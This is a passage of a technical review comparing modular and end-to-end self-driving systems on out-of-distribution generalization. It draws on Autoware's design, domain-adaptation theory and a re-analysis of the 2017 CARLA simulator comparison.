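# Does explicit world structure improve generalization out of distribution? Evidence from self-driving systems

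## Modular and end-to-end driving systems, and what counts as a new condition

A self-driving system is software that turns readings from cameras, radar, lidar (a laser range sensor) and satellite positioning into steering, throttle and brake commands. For most of the field's history, engineers have built it as a modular pipeline, with separate programs for perception, prediction, planning and control that each pass their output to the next in a fixed format. An end-to-end system instead uses one trained network to turn sensor input into a planned path or control commands. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) traces this approach to ALVINN, a small neural network from 1988 that steered using a camera and a laser range finder.

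A modular pipeline describes the scene in categories that engineers chose (objects, lanes, free space, predicted paths) and bases its decisions on that description, which is called explicit world structure here. An end-to-end system may contain some of this structure or none. Researchers disagree about whether the structure helps a car in conditions that its builders did not foresee.

### One blocked lane, two systems

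Suppose a car is driving at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) on a two-lane street. A row of traffic cones closes its lane, and the other lane is free.

Autoware, an open-source driving system, shows how a modular pipeline works. Localization first places the car on a map that stores lane shapes, lane connections and traffic rules. Perception then runs in stages. Detection finds the position and velocity of objects, tracking matches detections from one frame to the next, and prediction extrapolates each object's path. This produces a list of objects, each with a class label from a closed set. ROS, a common framework for robot software, carries these labels in a message format called *ObjectClassification*. The format has twelve values, including car, pedestrian, animal, "hazard" and "unknown", but none for a cone, so a cone would presumably reach the planner as "unknown" or "hazard".

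Planning starts from the route, a set of lane identifiers on the map. A hand-written module then filters the object list using rules documented in Autoware's *Avoidance module for static objects*. It drops objects that are moving, that already leave enough room beside the planned path, or whose class is not on its list of things to steer around. The documented default list includes "unknown" but not "hazard", so the label the detector assigns may already determine whether this module steers around the cones. The module draws a rectangle around each remaining object and computes a sideways shift from the object's overhang, half the car's width and a safety margin. By default, the full margin is half a metre for an unknown object and one metre for a parked car, because a door might open.

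The module also computes where the shift must begin. For a shift of *l* metres at speed *v*, with a limit *j* on lateral jerk (the rate at which sideways acceleration changes), the manoeuvre takes a distance of

4 · *v* · (*l* / 2*j*)^(1/3).

A two-metre shift at 10 metres per second, with an assumed jerk limit of 0.2 m/s³, takes about 68 metres, and the car signals for the 20 metres before that. If traffic in the next lane makes the shift unsafe, the car stops in front of the cones and waits. Later stages smooth the path and set the speed, and a validator checks the result. According to Autoware's *Planning component design*, the control component then receives a trajectory, usually covering ten seconds in steps of a tenth of a second, and works out the steering and braking needed to follow it.

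On the same street, the simplest end-to-end systems would use a neural network with no intermediate variable that represents a cone, a lane or a distance to keep. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) gives the example of conditional imitation learning, in which a network maps a camera image, a few measurements and a command such as "turn left" directly to an action. Early layers compute numerical features from the pixels, later layers combine them, and the last layer outputs the controls. Other networks output a short series of waypoints for a controller to follow.

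The network learns its behaviour through training, most often on recordings of an expert driver. For each recorded situation *s* with the expert's action *a*, training adjusts the weights θ of the network π so that the average of ℓ(π_θ(*s*), *a*) becomes small, where ℓ measures the distance between the network's action and the expert's. If the recordings contain many closed lanes in which the driver moved left, the network's output will come to bend left in front of cones. But the formula does not determine which part of the input produces the bend. It could be the cones, the warning sign in front of them, or the fact that the car has already slowed down. Chen and colleagues call a network's reliance on such a false correlate causal confusion.

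Chen and colleagues credit modular designs with interpretability and easy debugging, but note that engineers tune each module to a different target, errors compound from one module to the next, and information is lost along the way. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, observes that an object detector typically passes on a bounding box and a class label and omits the surrounding context. If a road worker beside the cones were waving traffic through, the planner would receive the label "pedestrian" but no information about the gesture.

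### Between the extremes

"End-to-end" describes how engineers train a system and doesn't specify what the system contains. Chen and colleagues define the term as a fully differentiable program from raw sensor data to a plan or controls. "Differentiable" means that training can trace an error in the final plan back through every component and correct each one. Such a program may well compute boxes and lanes along the way. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that modern designs no longer differ in whether they use intermediate representations, which are scene descriptions computed between the sensors and the driving decision. It is more useful to sort systems by what the decision depends on.

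A rule-based planner that works on detected objects, like the avoidance module above, is at one end of the range. Its behaviour follows from hand-written rules and cost functions. According to Autoware's *Architecture 2.0*, it is still the default in the current release, but users can switch to a learned planner, trained on demonstrations or by trial and error. The learned planner also takes the tracked objects, the map, the route and the traffic lights as input, and replaces only the rules.

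Researchers have studied the same arrangement closely in PlanT 2.0 (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025), a network built for the driving simulator CARLA. The network has 41 million parameters and was trained on 500,000 scenes from a rule-based expert driver. It takes a list of objects and a route as input, not images. It outputs one set of points that determines the path, and therefore the steering, and another that determines the speed (*Attention Is Not Relevance*, 2026).

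The object list in PlanT 2.0 is a bottleneck, meaning an intermediate representation that all information about the scene must pass through to reach the planner. If the list omits a hay bale, the hay bale cannot influence the path, even if the cameras recorded it. Guan and colleagues warn that such lists may miss small obstacles, road texture and objects of unusual shape. Autoware's object list is only a partial bottleneck, because its planner also receives the raw lidar points that do not belong to the ground and uses them for emergency stops, so the car can still stop for a cone that the detector misses.

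In CARLA experiments, the simulator usually fills in PlanT 2.0's object list with the true positions, which makes it a privileged planner, so any mistake it makes is a planning mistake. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) removed the cones from a construction site that PlanT 2.0 had handled perfectly, but left the large warning sign standing in the lane. The score fell from 100 to 0. Describing the scene in clean categories did not stop the planner from learning a shortcut within those categories, apparently "cones at the side mean change lanes".

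TransFuser++, a network that combines camera and lidar data, uses the same internal features to predict a driving plan and perception results such as boxes around vehicles. The boxes are an auxiliary output that describes the scene, and the driving decision need not use them. In one test by Gerstenecker and colleagues, a vehicle blocked the road. TransFuser++ placed a correct box around the vehicle but planned to continue at full speed, and the car hit it.

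Auxiliary outputs may still improve driving indirectly. Guan and colleagues consider them one of the main reasons modern systems work, because predicting boxes and lanes gives a network far more feedback per training scene than a single recorded path does. They also distinguish auxiliary tasks used only during training from outputs that remain visible while the car drives, which are the only ones that can help someone diagnose a particular failure.

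Conditional imitation learning, the plain network in the cone scene, has no auxiliary outputs. Vision-language-action models, a more recent design, are built on a language model that reads images and can output text as well as a path. SimLingo, for example, drives from a single front camera and can describe the scene in words. Unless the path is computed from the text, a sentence like "I am moving left because of the cones" is an auxiliary output, like the box in TransFuser++, and may not give the reason for the manoeuvre. Guan and colleagues list mismatch between explanation and action among the known risks.

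Explicit structure can also be used to check a finished plan. The roadmap in Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* ends with a hybrid in which one network proposes a path and a separate "safety guardian" compares it with the output of dedicated obstacle detectors. Autoware has not built this yet. This design complicates any comparison of "structured" and "unstructured" systems, because a network that doesn't explicitly represent objects may still have its path checked by a component that does.

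### What makes a condition new

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was built for or trained on and those it meets. Conditions are in distribution if they resemble the training conditions and out of distribution if they differ in a stated respect. The terms come from machine learning but also apply to hand-written rules, with the cases the engineers had in mind taking the place of training data. Autoware's avoidance module, for example, was written on the assumption that nobody parks inside an intersection. It also cannot steer around a car that has broken down in the middle of a lane, because its rules count a vehicle as parked only if it is away from the lane centre. Such a breakdown is out of distribution for those rules. Developers formally declare some of their assumptions as an operational design domain, which specifies the roads, speeds, weather and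 hours in which a system is meant to drive, but cars also break down inside that domain.

The cone scene can become new in several ways, and each strains a different part of a modular pipeline.

| Kind of shift | The cone scene, changed | Part of the pipeline under most strain |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The cones are blue, or snow covers the warning sign | Detection and class labels |
| Place | The same cones stand in a city with other lane markings and driving habits | Map, prediction, traffic rules |
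| Weather | Heavy rain or low sun | Sensors, and through them everything else |
| New objects | Hay bales close the lane | The list of object classes |
| New behaviour | Trucks close both lanes, and the car has to stop and wait | The planner |

No single test covers the whole table. *Fail2Drive* changes objects, appearances and required behaviours, but it keeps the place fixed and has no weather scenarios. It also includes a case missing from the table, in which familiar objects appear where they should not affect driving. For example, a car should drive on when a construction site is in the opposite lane, so a system that swerves whenever it detects a cone fails.

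Comparisons between architectures also go wrong most easily when the weather or place changes. Autoware credits lidar and radar with robustness in fog, heavy snow and darkness, so an experiment in which a pipeline with lidar beats a camera-only network in fog mostly measures the effect of the lidar. Maps cause a similar problem. Autoware rates a stack with a detailed map as more robust than one with an ordinary navigation map, but the second can drive in more places, and the first has no score outside its mapped area.

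A driving system can also cause a shift through its own actions. An expert's recordings contain few views from half a metre off the expert's line, so a network trained on them receives an unusual input if it drifts that far. Its next output is then likely to be worse, and the errors can grow until the car leaves the road. Guan and colleagues describe this compounding as a basic weakness of imitation. It shows up only in a closed-loop test, where the system's actions determine its next input. An open-loop test compares each output with a recording, and the next input is the next recorded frame whatever the system does, so drift can't build up. Tests on public roads are also closed-loop, but a safety driver usually takes over early. A switch from automated to human driving, whether the driver or the system initiates it, is called a disengagement.

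### The score under shift and the generalization gap

One measure of how well a system copes with a shift is its score in the shifted conditions. Another is the generalization gap, which is the drop in its score from familiar to shifted conditions. The two measures can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

Suppose system A scores 90 on familiar roads and 60 on unfamiliar ones, while system B scores 60 and 54. A drives better in both settings, so it is the better choice for an unfamiliar city. But B retains more of its performance, losing a tenth of its score while A loses a third.

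*Fail2Drive* reports the change in score between a familiar route and its altered twin as a percentage of the familiar score. *BLUE* (2026) writes this as 100 · (*M*_gen − *M*_ID) / *M*_ID, where *M*_ID is the score on the familiar route and *M*_gen is the score on its altered twin. SimLingo fell from 80.9 to 62.2, a loss of 23.1 percent. HiP-AD, a six-camera network, fell from 72.4 to 61.5, a loss of 15.1 percent. SimLingo still scored slightly higher than HiP-AD on the altered routes, despite a much larger percentage loss.

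A system can show a small gap because it already fails most of the familiar routes and has little score left to lose on the altered ones. TCP, an older single-camera network, lost only 9.1 percent in the same test, from 30.3 to 27.5. The gap is informative when comparing systems of similar skill, but other comparisons should also include the raw scores.

### Two hypotheses about structure

According to the first hypothesis, explicit world structure prevents failures. A planner that works on "object, 40 metres ahead, in my lane" should act the same whether the object is orange or blue, provided that perception still reports it. If this is right, then among systems with the same sensors and comparable training data, those with more structure should have smaller generalization gaps, and removing the structure from a system should widen its gap. A bottleneck should help more than an auxiliary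 output, which the planner can ignore. The benefit should be largest for changes of appearance and smallest for objects that fit none of the engineers' categories, where structure may even be a handicap.

The second hypothesis is that structure only makes failures more legible, meaning easier for an outside person to diagnose from the system's internal records. After a collision with the cones, Autoware's records could show that the detector classified them as "hazard" and that the avoidance module ignored them because of that class. The module can already print its reason for ignoring an object. The plain network's records would contain an image, several million numbers and a path. If this hypothesis is right, systems with and without structure should fail about equally often under a given shift, but investigators should find the cause faster and agree on it more often when the system has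 structure.

Some researchers expect explicit structure to hurt generalization. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) hold that large end-to-end models generalize better to novel situations than modular systems do, and Kapse describes modular systems as easier to interpret but weaker at generalizing. Nebot and Berrio Perez attribute the advantage of end-to-end models to training on a vastly larger range of situations. But a situation that a car fleet has already recorded a thousand times is no longer out of distribution, and a learned planner that works from detected objects could in principle train on the same recordings. Testing whether structure itself hurts generalization would require holding the training data constant, which commercial systems almost never allow.

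Both hypotheses could be true, since a design can fail less often and also leave clearer records when it does fail, but they need different evidence. A crash report that traces a collision to one misclassified object is evidence of legibility, but it provides very little evidence about prevention because investigators only examine the crashes that happened.

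## What learning theory predicts about built-in structure

Learning theory is the mathematical study of when a system that has learned from one set of examples will do well on others. It gives reasons to expect that built-in structure helps with some shifts from the training data and hurts with others, but it can't settle whether structure prevents failures on real roads.

### A bound on error in new conditions

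The standard result on distribution shift is an adaptation bound that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a car has to stop. Let *h* be a predictor that training could produce, S the familiar conditions (the "source") and T the shifted ones (the "target"). Then

ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½ *d*(S, T) + λ.

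The source error ε_S(*h*) is the share of familiar scenes in which the predictor *h* decides wrongly, and the target error ε_T(*h*) is the same share in shifted scenes. The divergence *d* measures how much the two sets of scenes differ, based on how often the available predictors disagree with each other. A pair of predictors may disagree more often in one set than in the other, and *d* is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rate across all pairs, so it lies between 0 and 2. The best joint predictor is the one with the lowest sum of source and target error, and λ is that sum. If λ is large, no predictor does well in both sets.

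The proof has three steps. In shifted scenes, *h*'s error rate is at most the best joint predictor's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate exceeds the rate in familiar scenes by at most ½ *d*. In familiar scenes, the two disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

A made-up example shows how an object list affects these terms. Suppose a vehicle blocks the lane in half of the training scenes, so the car has to stop, and the lane is clear in the other half. In one shift, every vehicle has a colour that never occurred in training. In another, a tenth of the scenes have a hay bale in a lane that would otherwise be clear. An image-based predictor can in principle tell all these scenes apart. The detector recognizes vehicles of any colour but has no class for hay bales and omits them, so a planner behind a bottleneck receives only "vehicle" or an empty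 list.

| Shift | Images: ½ *d* | Images: λ | Object list: ½ *d* | Object list: λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in a new colour | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hay bales in a tenth of scenes | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

With the new colour, an image network that was perfect in training might miss every vehicle, so the bound allows a target error of 0.5. The bound is only an upper limit, so the network might also miss none. The object list doesn't change with the colour, so the bound is zero when the list is the input.

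With the hay bales, the ceiling is 0.1 for both designs, but with the object list that 0.1 comes from λ instead of the divergence. A scene with a bale produces the same empty list as a clear lane, so a planner that was perfect in training will drive into every bale. The image network has a chance of stopping. More generally, Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) proved in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that fixing a representation can never raise the divergence or lower λ, compared with letting the learner choose any representation.

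This matters in practice because engineers can estimate the divergence without labels, by training a classifier to tell familiar recordings from shifted ones, but would need the correct decisions for the shifted scenes to estimate λ. A team that compared object lists from before and after the hay bales arrived would find no difference and might conclude that the system was safe to use.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved that without labelled examples from the target, no algorithm can guarantee success from a small divergence alone or a small λ alone, even if the correct answer for each input never changes. In one example, source points labelled 0 alternate along a line with target points labelled 1. Simple threshold predictors can barely tell the two sets apart, so the divergence is small, but a threshold predictor that is right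 on one set is almost always wrong on the other.

An early experiment on text shows that performance on new data can depend heavily on what a representation discards. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues trained a program to label words by part of speech in financial news, then tested it on biomedical abstracts. With all three million original features, the measured divergence between the two kinds of text was 1.80, and the program mislabelled 25.3 percent of the biomedical words. Randomly compressing the features to 200 numbers cut the divergence to 0.22 but raised the error to 56.1 percent. A compression built around words common in both kinds of text reached about the same divergence, 0.21, but its error was 21.6 percent, a modest improvement over the original features. That compression relied on unlabelled biomedical text, and no such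 sample exists for a condition that nobody foresaw.

End-to-end training doesn't avoid the trade-off if it is meant to make new conditions look like old ones. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a representation makes the distributions of familiar (source) and new (target) inputs identical and allows zero source error, but every predictor that uses it and has zero source error is wrong on the whole target. For a milder example, suppose a car has to stop in 10 percent of familiar scenes and 30 percent of new ones. If the planner's inputs have the same distribution in both, it will stop equally often in both. A planner that makes no mistakes in the familiar scenes will therefore stop in only 10 percent of the new ones, and be wrong in at least 20 percent of them.

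### How much data each design needs

The best-known theoretical case for structure in driving comes from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) use "semantic abstraction" to mean a modular design. They start with how to check a finished system. If it fails in a fraction ε of scenes, testers need on the order of 1/ε scenes to see even one failure, which is an enormous number at the low failure rates a car must reach.

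Now suppose a certain accident happens only if *T* separate things go wrong together. The camera misses a vehicle, say, the radar misses it too, and the vehicle is in a dangerous position. Write *z*₁, …, *z_T* for these events. If each event is at most *c* times as likely when the earlier ones have occurred as it is in general, then

P(accident) ≤ *c*^*T* · P(*z*₁) · … · P(*z_T*).

If three events each have a probability of one in a million and *c* = 1.1, the product is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Testers can estimate each factor separately, so the same data support a much lower bound. If they see no failure of the whole system in a million scenes, the lemma gives a failure rate of at most about 12 in a million, with 95 percent confidence. If none of the three events occurred in those scenes, the data would support a bound of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵.

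For the whole car, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add up the modules' failure probabilities, double the sum, and add the probability that the car fails even though every module works. They take this last probability to be close to zero and give a sudden tyre explosion as an example of such a failure.

The argument depends almost entirely on *c*. For vehicle detection, they defend a value of at most 1 by pointing out that dangerous vehicles are close and therefore easy to see, and that odd-looking ones are more often at the roadside than straight ahead. The assumption is harder to defend for two sensors. Suppose camera and radar each miss one object in a million, but one scene in ten million contains an object that both miss. The joint failure rate is then 100,000 times what independence would give, so *c* is at least 100,000. Testers can't easily check *c*, because they would need recordings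 of joint failures, which are as rare as the accidents the argument was meant to save them from waiting for. The hay bale is also hard to place in this scheme, because if no module is designed to detect hay bales, it belongs to the remainder that they assume away.

The probabilities in the argument are also all defined over one fixed distribution of scenes, so it provides no guarantee under shift. Its saving comes from having several safeguards, any one of which prevents the accident, so a team could add an independent obstacle detector to an end-to-end network and claim the same product of failure probabilities. The "safety guardian" on Autoware's roadmap is roughly this design.

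In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) gave a network several small images, each with one sloping line, and trained it to tell whether the number of downward slopes was even or odd. One part of the network scored each image and another combined the scores. When trained only on the final answer, the network learned the task for one or two images but failed completely for three or more, even after 20,000 training steps. When the researchers also supplied the slope of each line, it learned within 2,500 steps. Training follows the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the weights reduce the error. The researchers showed in a simplified version that the useful part of the gradient shrinks exponentially with the number of images.

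Both versions of the network had the same architecture, with a bottleneck that let the second part see only the scores. The bottleneck didn't help until the researchers added labels for the intermediate quantity. For driving, this supports training a network to predict boxes and lanes, which an auxiliary output does just as well as a bottleneck. It offers little support for forcing the planner to work from the boxes alone.

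Even-or-odd tasks are also an extreme case, because one misread image always flips the answer, while misplacing a parked car 80 metres away usually changes nothing. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that the 2017 analysis does not strictly prove that gradient training must fail on these tasks. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) describes an opposite case, an even-or-odd task on which training one layer at a time gets no usable signal but training all the layers together works.

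Later theory has narrowed the claim about data. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, note that the exponential gap of 2016 concerns verification, not training. They proved that some tasks that no efficient algorithm can learn from final answers alone become learnable when training includes the intermediate results. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, studied systems that reach an answer by applying one rule *T* times. They showed that the number of examples needed doesn't depend on *T* when the intermediate steps are labelled. With only final answers, it grows at most in proportion to *T*, and practically any rate up to that is possible, including no growth. A driving pipeline has about four stages, so the difference would be small, although the theorem doesn't strictly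 apply because the stages follow different rules. In an example from *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025), the main advantage of labelled steps is that training takes less computing time.

All these results assume that test scenes come from the same distribution as the training scenes. They apply to distribution shift only indirectly, because a system that needs fewer examples can learn a rare condition from a handful of recordings. Driving experiments can test this by training systems with and without scene representations.

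### Errors passed from module to module

Errors can compound in a modular pipeline. If perception, prediction and planning each fail independently in 1 percent of scenes, and the car needs all three, it fails in 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97 percent, of scenes. When failures have a common cause, they tend to occur in the same scenes, so a chain of modules fails less often than it would if the failures were independent, and a set of backups fails more often.

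| Failures of three parts, 1% each | Car fails if any part fails | Car fails only if all parts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| Half of each part's failures share one cause | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| All failures coincide | 1% | 1% |

Shared causes of failure lower a chain's total failure rate, because the failures occur in the same scenes, but they make backups much more likely to fail together. If low sun causes half the failures of every part, the car fails 5,000 times as often as it would if the parts failed independently. Heavy rain could easily raise each part's failure rate to 10 percent and make the failures coincide. Three backups would then fail together in 10 percent of scenes, compared with 0.1 percent if they failed independently. So under the shift that engineers added redundancy to handle, it may lose most of the safety it adds in normal conditions.

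The table treats each module as either right or wrong. Wies and colleagues prove that the total error in such a chain never exceeds the sum of the separate errors, here 3 percent, regardless of how the failures overlap. The proof relies on each correct intermediate answer being exactly the symbol the next step was trained on. But the positions and speeds in a driving pipeline are never exactly right. Perception may well pass its own test while getting a cyclist's sideways speed wrong by half a metre per second. After three seconds, that error makes the predicted position wrong by 1.5 metres, enough to put the cyclist in the car's lane.

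Suppose such small errors occur in 5 percent of scenes, and that the prediction module, which was built using exact positions, fails in 20 percent of those scenes. Its failure rate rises from 1 to 1.95 percent, and the failure rate of the whole chain rises to 3.9 percent, although every module still passes its own test. End-to-end training reduces this problem because the later layers are trained on the earlier layers' actual output, including its errors. A modular team can get some of the same benefit by training its predictor on recorded detector output instead of exact positions. Neither remedy covers the different pattern of errors that occurs in fog or in a new city.

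### Built-in knowledge against computation

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues against built-in knowledge. He concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use computation eventually win by a large margin. He says researchers build in what they know about a field because it helps during a typical project, when computing power seems fixed, but computing becomes vastly cheaper over a slightly longer time. In chess, for example, massive, deep search defeated the world champion Kasparov in 1997, after most computer-chess researchers had pursued methods based on human understanding of the game.

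For driving, the chess analogy suggests that large networks trained on fleet recordings will overtake object lists and hand-written avoidance rules, but it counts against the rules more than against describing the scene as objects. A chess program searches over the exact positions of all the pieces using the exact rules of the game, so in the terms used here it is a privileged planner with perfect explicit world structure. In 1997, computation replaced human strategy and kept that structure. A chess program can also generate any position, whereas more computing power can supply examples of a hazard that no car has met only through a simulator, and only if someone thinks to include the hazard.

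Small experiments on images partly support each side. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) compared models that encode a picture as separate objects with models that use one dense encoding, on questions about new combinations of familiar shapes and textures. The object-based models did better on the harder combinations and when data or computing power was limited. The dense models matched or sometimes beat them on the easier combinations, but typically only with large, varied training data and a bigger network on top. That is roughly the pattern Sutton describes, at least for the easier combinations. In *COGITAO* (2025), a test of visual reasoning, enlarging models from 1 million to 25 million parameters did not noticeably improve their performance on new combinations. Models of that size are tiny, though, so the result is weak evidence about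 much larger ones.

The dispute may be partly about whether engineers build in the structure or the system learns it. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent whose decisions stay close to optimal across a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its surroundings. An end-to-end system that handled many kinds of shift well would therefore contain world structure, even if engineers hadn't put it there. But the theorem doesn't imply that this structure would consist of lanes and boxes, or that crash investigators could read it.

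### Predictions for each kind of shift

When appearance changes, the bound implies, as the first hypothesis does, that a planner that takes an object list as input should lose less performance than one that takes images. A privileged planner should lose none, because its input stays the same. If systems with and without a bottleneck lost the same amount while their detectors kept working, the divergence argument would be of little use for driving.

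Built-in structure should also help with new arrangements of familiar objects, mostly where training data are scarce. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024) derives that the number of examples a modular network needs doesn't grow with the size of the task, provided each module receives only a limited number of inputs. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) adds that the modules must match the structure of the task. Even under these conditions, the advantage is not guaranteed, because a new arrangement changes the object list, and PlanT 2.0 failed when the cones disappeared from its list.

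A strict bottleneck, where the planner sees only a list of detected objects, should remain a handicap for objects outside the engineers' categories, however much the planner trains on those lists. Adding a new class or a second input channel, such as Autoware's raw lidar points, should remove the handicap. Structure should also not help a learned planner when the same description calls for a different action than it did in training, for example under another country's priority rules.

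In bad weather, the outcome should depend more on whether the sensors fail together than on the architecture. Test teams could check whether they do by comparing the rate at which camera and lidar both miss an object in rain with the product of their separate miss rates.

If a scene requires a manoeuvre that no demonstration contained, a learned planner should do about as badly as an image-based network with similar training, even with true object positions from the simulator. A rule-based planner could do better, but only if its rules or its search over possible paths cover the manoeuvre.

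## Simulator experiments that compare whole driving systems

The most direct way to check these predictions is to run a modular pipeline and an end-to-end system on the same roads, change the conditions and count the failures. A simulator lets researchers do this safely, with the same weather and traffic for every system. Such comparisons go back to 2017 and have not produced a consistent winner. The systems also differed in training data, sensors and engineering effort, so most of the score differences can't be attributed to structure.

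### A pipeline and two networks in a new town

*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced the simulator of that name and used it to compare three systems. The first was a modular pipeline. A segmentation network sorted every pixel of a camera image into five classes: road, sidewalk, lane marking, dynamic object and other static things. A second network estimated whether the car was near an intersection. A hand-written planner then switched between five states, such as following the road, turning left or stopping for a hazard, and produced waypoints that a conventional controller followed at about 20 km/h. The car had no detailed map, so apart from turn instructions, all the planner's information about the road came from perception, which made the segmented image a strict bottleneck.

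The second system used conditional imitation learning, like the plain network in the cone scene. The third was also an end-to-end network, but it learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), with rewards for progress and penalties for collisions and leaving its lane.

The three systems trained on very different amounts of data. The pipeline's segmentation network learned from 2,500 labelled images and its intersection detector from 500. The imitation network had about 14 hours of driving, or roughly half a million images at ten frames per second, and the reinforcement learning network drove for the equivalent of 12 days. An automated driver with access to the true positions of objects supplied 80 percent of the imitation network's demonstrations, and humans drove the rest. A fully labelled image carries more information than a recorded steering angle, so the amounts for the pipeline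 and the imitation network aren't directly comparable. But the researchers also varied the blur, noise and brightness of the imitation network's images to make it more robust, and did nothing similar for the pipeline.

All three systems trained in one town with 2.9 kilometres of road, in four weather conditions: clear day, clear sunset, daytime rain and wet streets after rain. The tests added a second town, with 1.4 kilometres of road and different textures and 3D models, and two new weather conditions, a cloudy day and soft rain at sunset. In the hardest of four tasks, the car had to reach a destination anywhere in town among other cars and pedestrians. It succeeded if it arrived within the time the best route would take at 10 km/h, even if it hit something on the way, and it was allowed to ignore traffic lights.

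| Successful drives in traffic | Pipeline | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training town, training weathers | 77% | 83% | 7% |
| Training town, new weathers | 89% | 82% | 2% |
| New town, training weathers | 24% | 38% | 2% |
| New town, new weathers | 44% | 42% | 4% |

In the new town, the pipeline lost 69 percent of its score and the imitation network lost 54 percent. The divergence argument predicts the reverse for a change of appearance, but that prediction assumed that perception would keep working, and here it didn't. New weather harmed neither system. The pipeline improved because its segmentation happened to work better in the two test weathers than in the training ones.

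The two end-to-end networks had equally little explicit structure, yet they scored 76 points apart in the training conditions. The pipeline and the imitation network were only 6 points apart. In this experiment, the training method mattered more than explicit structure.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe the pipeline's performance as bimodal. The whole system works well when segmentation finds the drivable road, but the car fails completely when it doesn't, because the planner has no path to follow. They consider the pipeline more fragile than the imitation network in this respect.

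Results on the easier tasks fit this description best in the new town with new weather. There the pipeline completed 50 percent of drives straight down an empty street, 50 percent of drives with one turn, 47 percent of longer routes and 44 percent of longer routes in traffic, so the difficulty of the task barely mattered. A pipeline that worked in one of the two new weathers and failed in the other would produce about these numbers, although the researchers did not publish results for each weather. In the new town with the training weathers, the rates were 92, 61, 24 and 24 percent, which looks more like a risk of failure at each intersection than a fault that is either present or absent. Adding traffic did not lower the completion rate on longer routes there, so the pipeline's main problem was finding the road.

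The bimodal pattern is also a small piece of evidence that the pipeline is more legible than the imitation network. The researchers could trace the pipeline's failures to one module, but they could explain the imitation network's failures only in general terms, by the fact that it had trained in a single town.

The pipeline did better on some types of collision. In the training town it drove 16.4 kilometres between collisions with other cars, compared with 3.3 for the imitation network, and 18.9 between collisions with pedestrians, compared with 6.4. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that end-to-end systems are vulnerable to rare events such as braking for a pedestrian, which seldom occurs during training. The pipeline needed no examples of braking because a rule stopped the car whenever the segmented image showed enough of an obstacle.

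That advantage disappeared in the new town. The pipeline hit a car every 0.51 kilometres and a pedestrian every 1.4, while the imitation network hit a car every 0.59 kilometres and a pedestrian every 1.9. The pipeline's rate of collisions with cars rose by a factor of 32, and the network's by a factor of between five and six. The pipeline's stopping rule hadn't changed, but it depended on a segmented image that was now often wrong.

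### How many drives are behind each percentage

Dosovitskiy and colleagues report 25 drives for each combination of task, town and set of weathers, but 25 drives can only produce multiples of 4 percent, and some of their results (77, 83 and 38 percent) are not. They probably ran 25 drives in each individual weather, for a total of 100 in the four training weathers and 50 in the two new ones. All the results of the two end-to-end networks are consistent with these totals. Three of the pipeline's results in new weather (95, 89 and 47 percent) are not, because 50 drives can only produce even percentages, so the exact number of drives remains uncertain.

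If the numbers were 100 and 50, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference between two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each from *n* drives, is about

1.96 · √( (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n* ).

| Driving in traffic | Pipeline minus imitation | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Training town, training weathers | −6 points | ±11 |
| Training town, new weathers | +7 points | ±14 |
| New town, training weathers | −14 points | ±13 |
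| New town, new weathers | +2 points | ±19 |

Only the difference in the new town with the training weathers exceeds its margin, and it does so narrowly. The generalization gaps are even harder to tell apart, because the pipeline lost 53 points there and the imitation network lost 45, a difference of 8 points with a margin of 17. The study shows that both systems got much worse in the new town, since each loss is about four times its margin. It also shows that the imitation network was better at driving straight ahead in the new town and new weathers, at 80 percent compared with 50 percent for the pipeline.

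Even these margins are probably too narrow, because the formula treats every drive as independent. If the segmentation network fails in one type of weather, all 25 drives in that weather may fail together, and the number of independent observations is then closer to the number of weather types. The researchers also tested only one trained agent of each kind, and a second training run could have scored differently.

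Later networks did far better on the same tasks. In *Learning by Cheating* (2019), Chen, Zhou and colleagues reported that a network driving from camera images succeeded 100 percent of the time on every task. They first trained a planner on the simulator's true layout of the scene, then trained the camera network to imitate the planner. The large loss of 2017 therefore reflects a weakness in that particular network and its training, and is little evidence about the limits of end-to-end driving.

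### Test cases with a safe way out

Some simulated scenarios leave a driving system no way to avoid a collision, so a collision doesn't always mean that the system made a mistake. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) constructed cases in which a safe response always exists. They call the method critical configuration testing.

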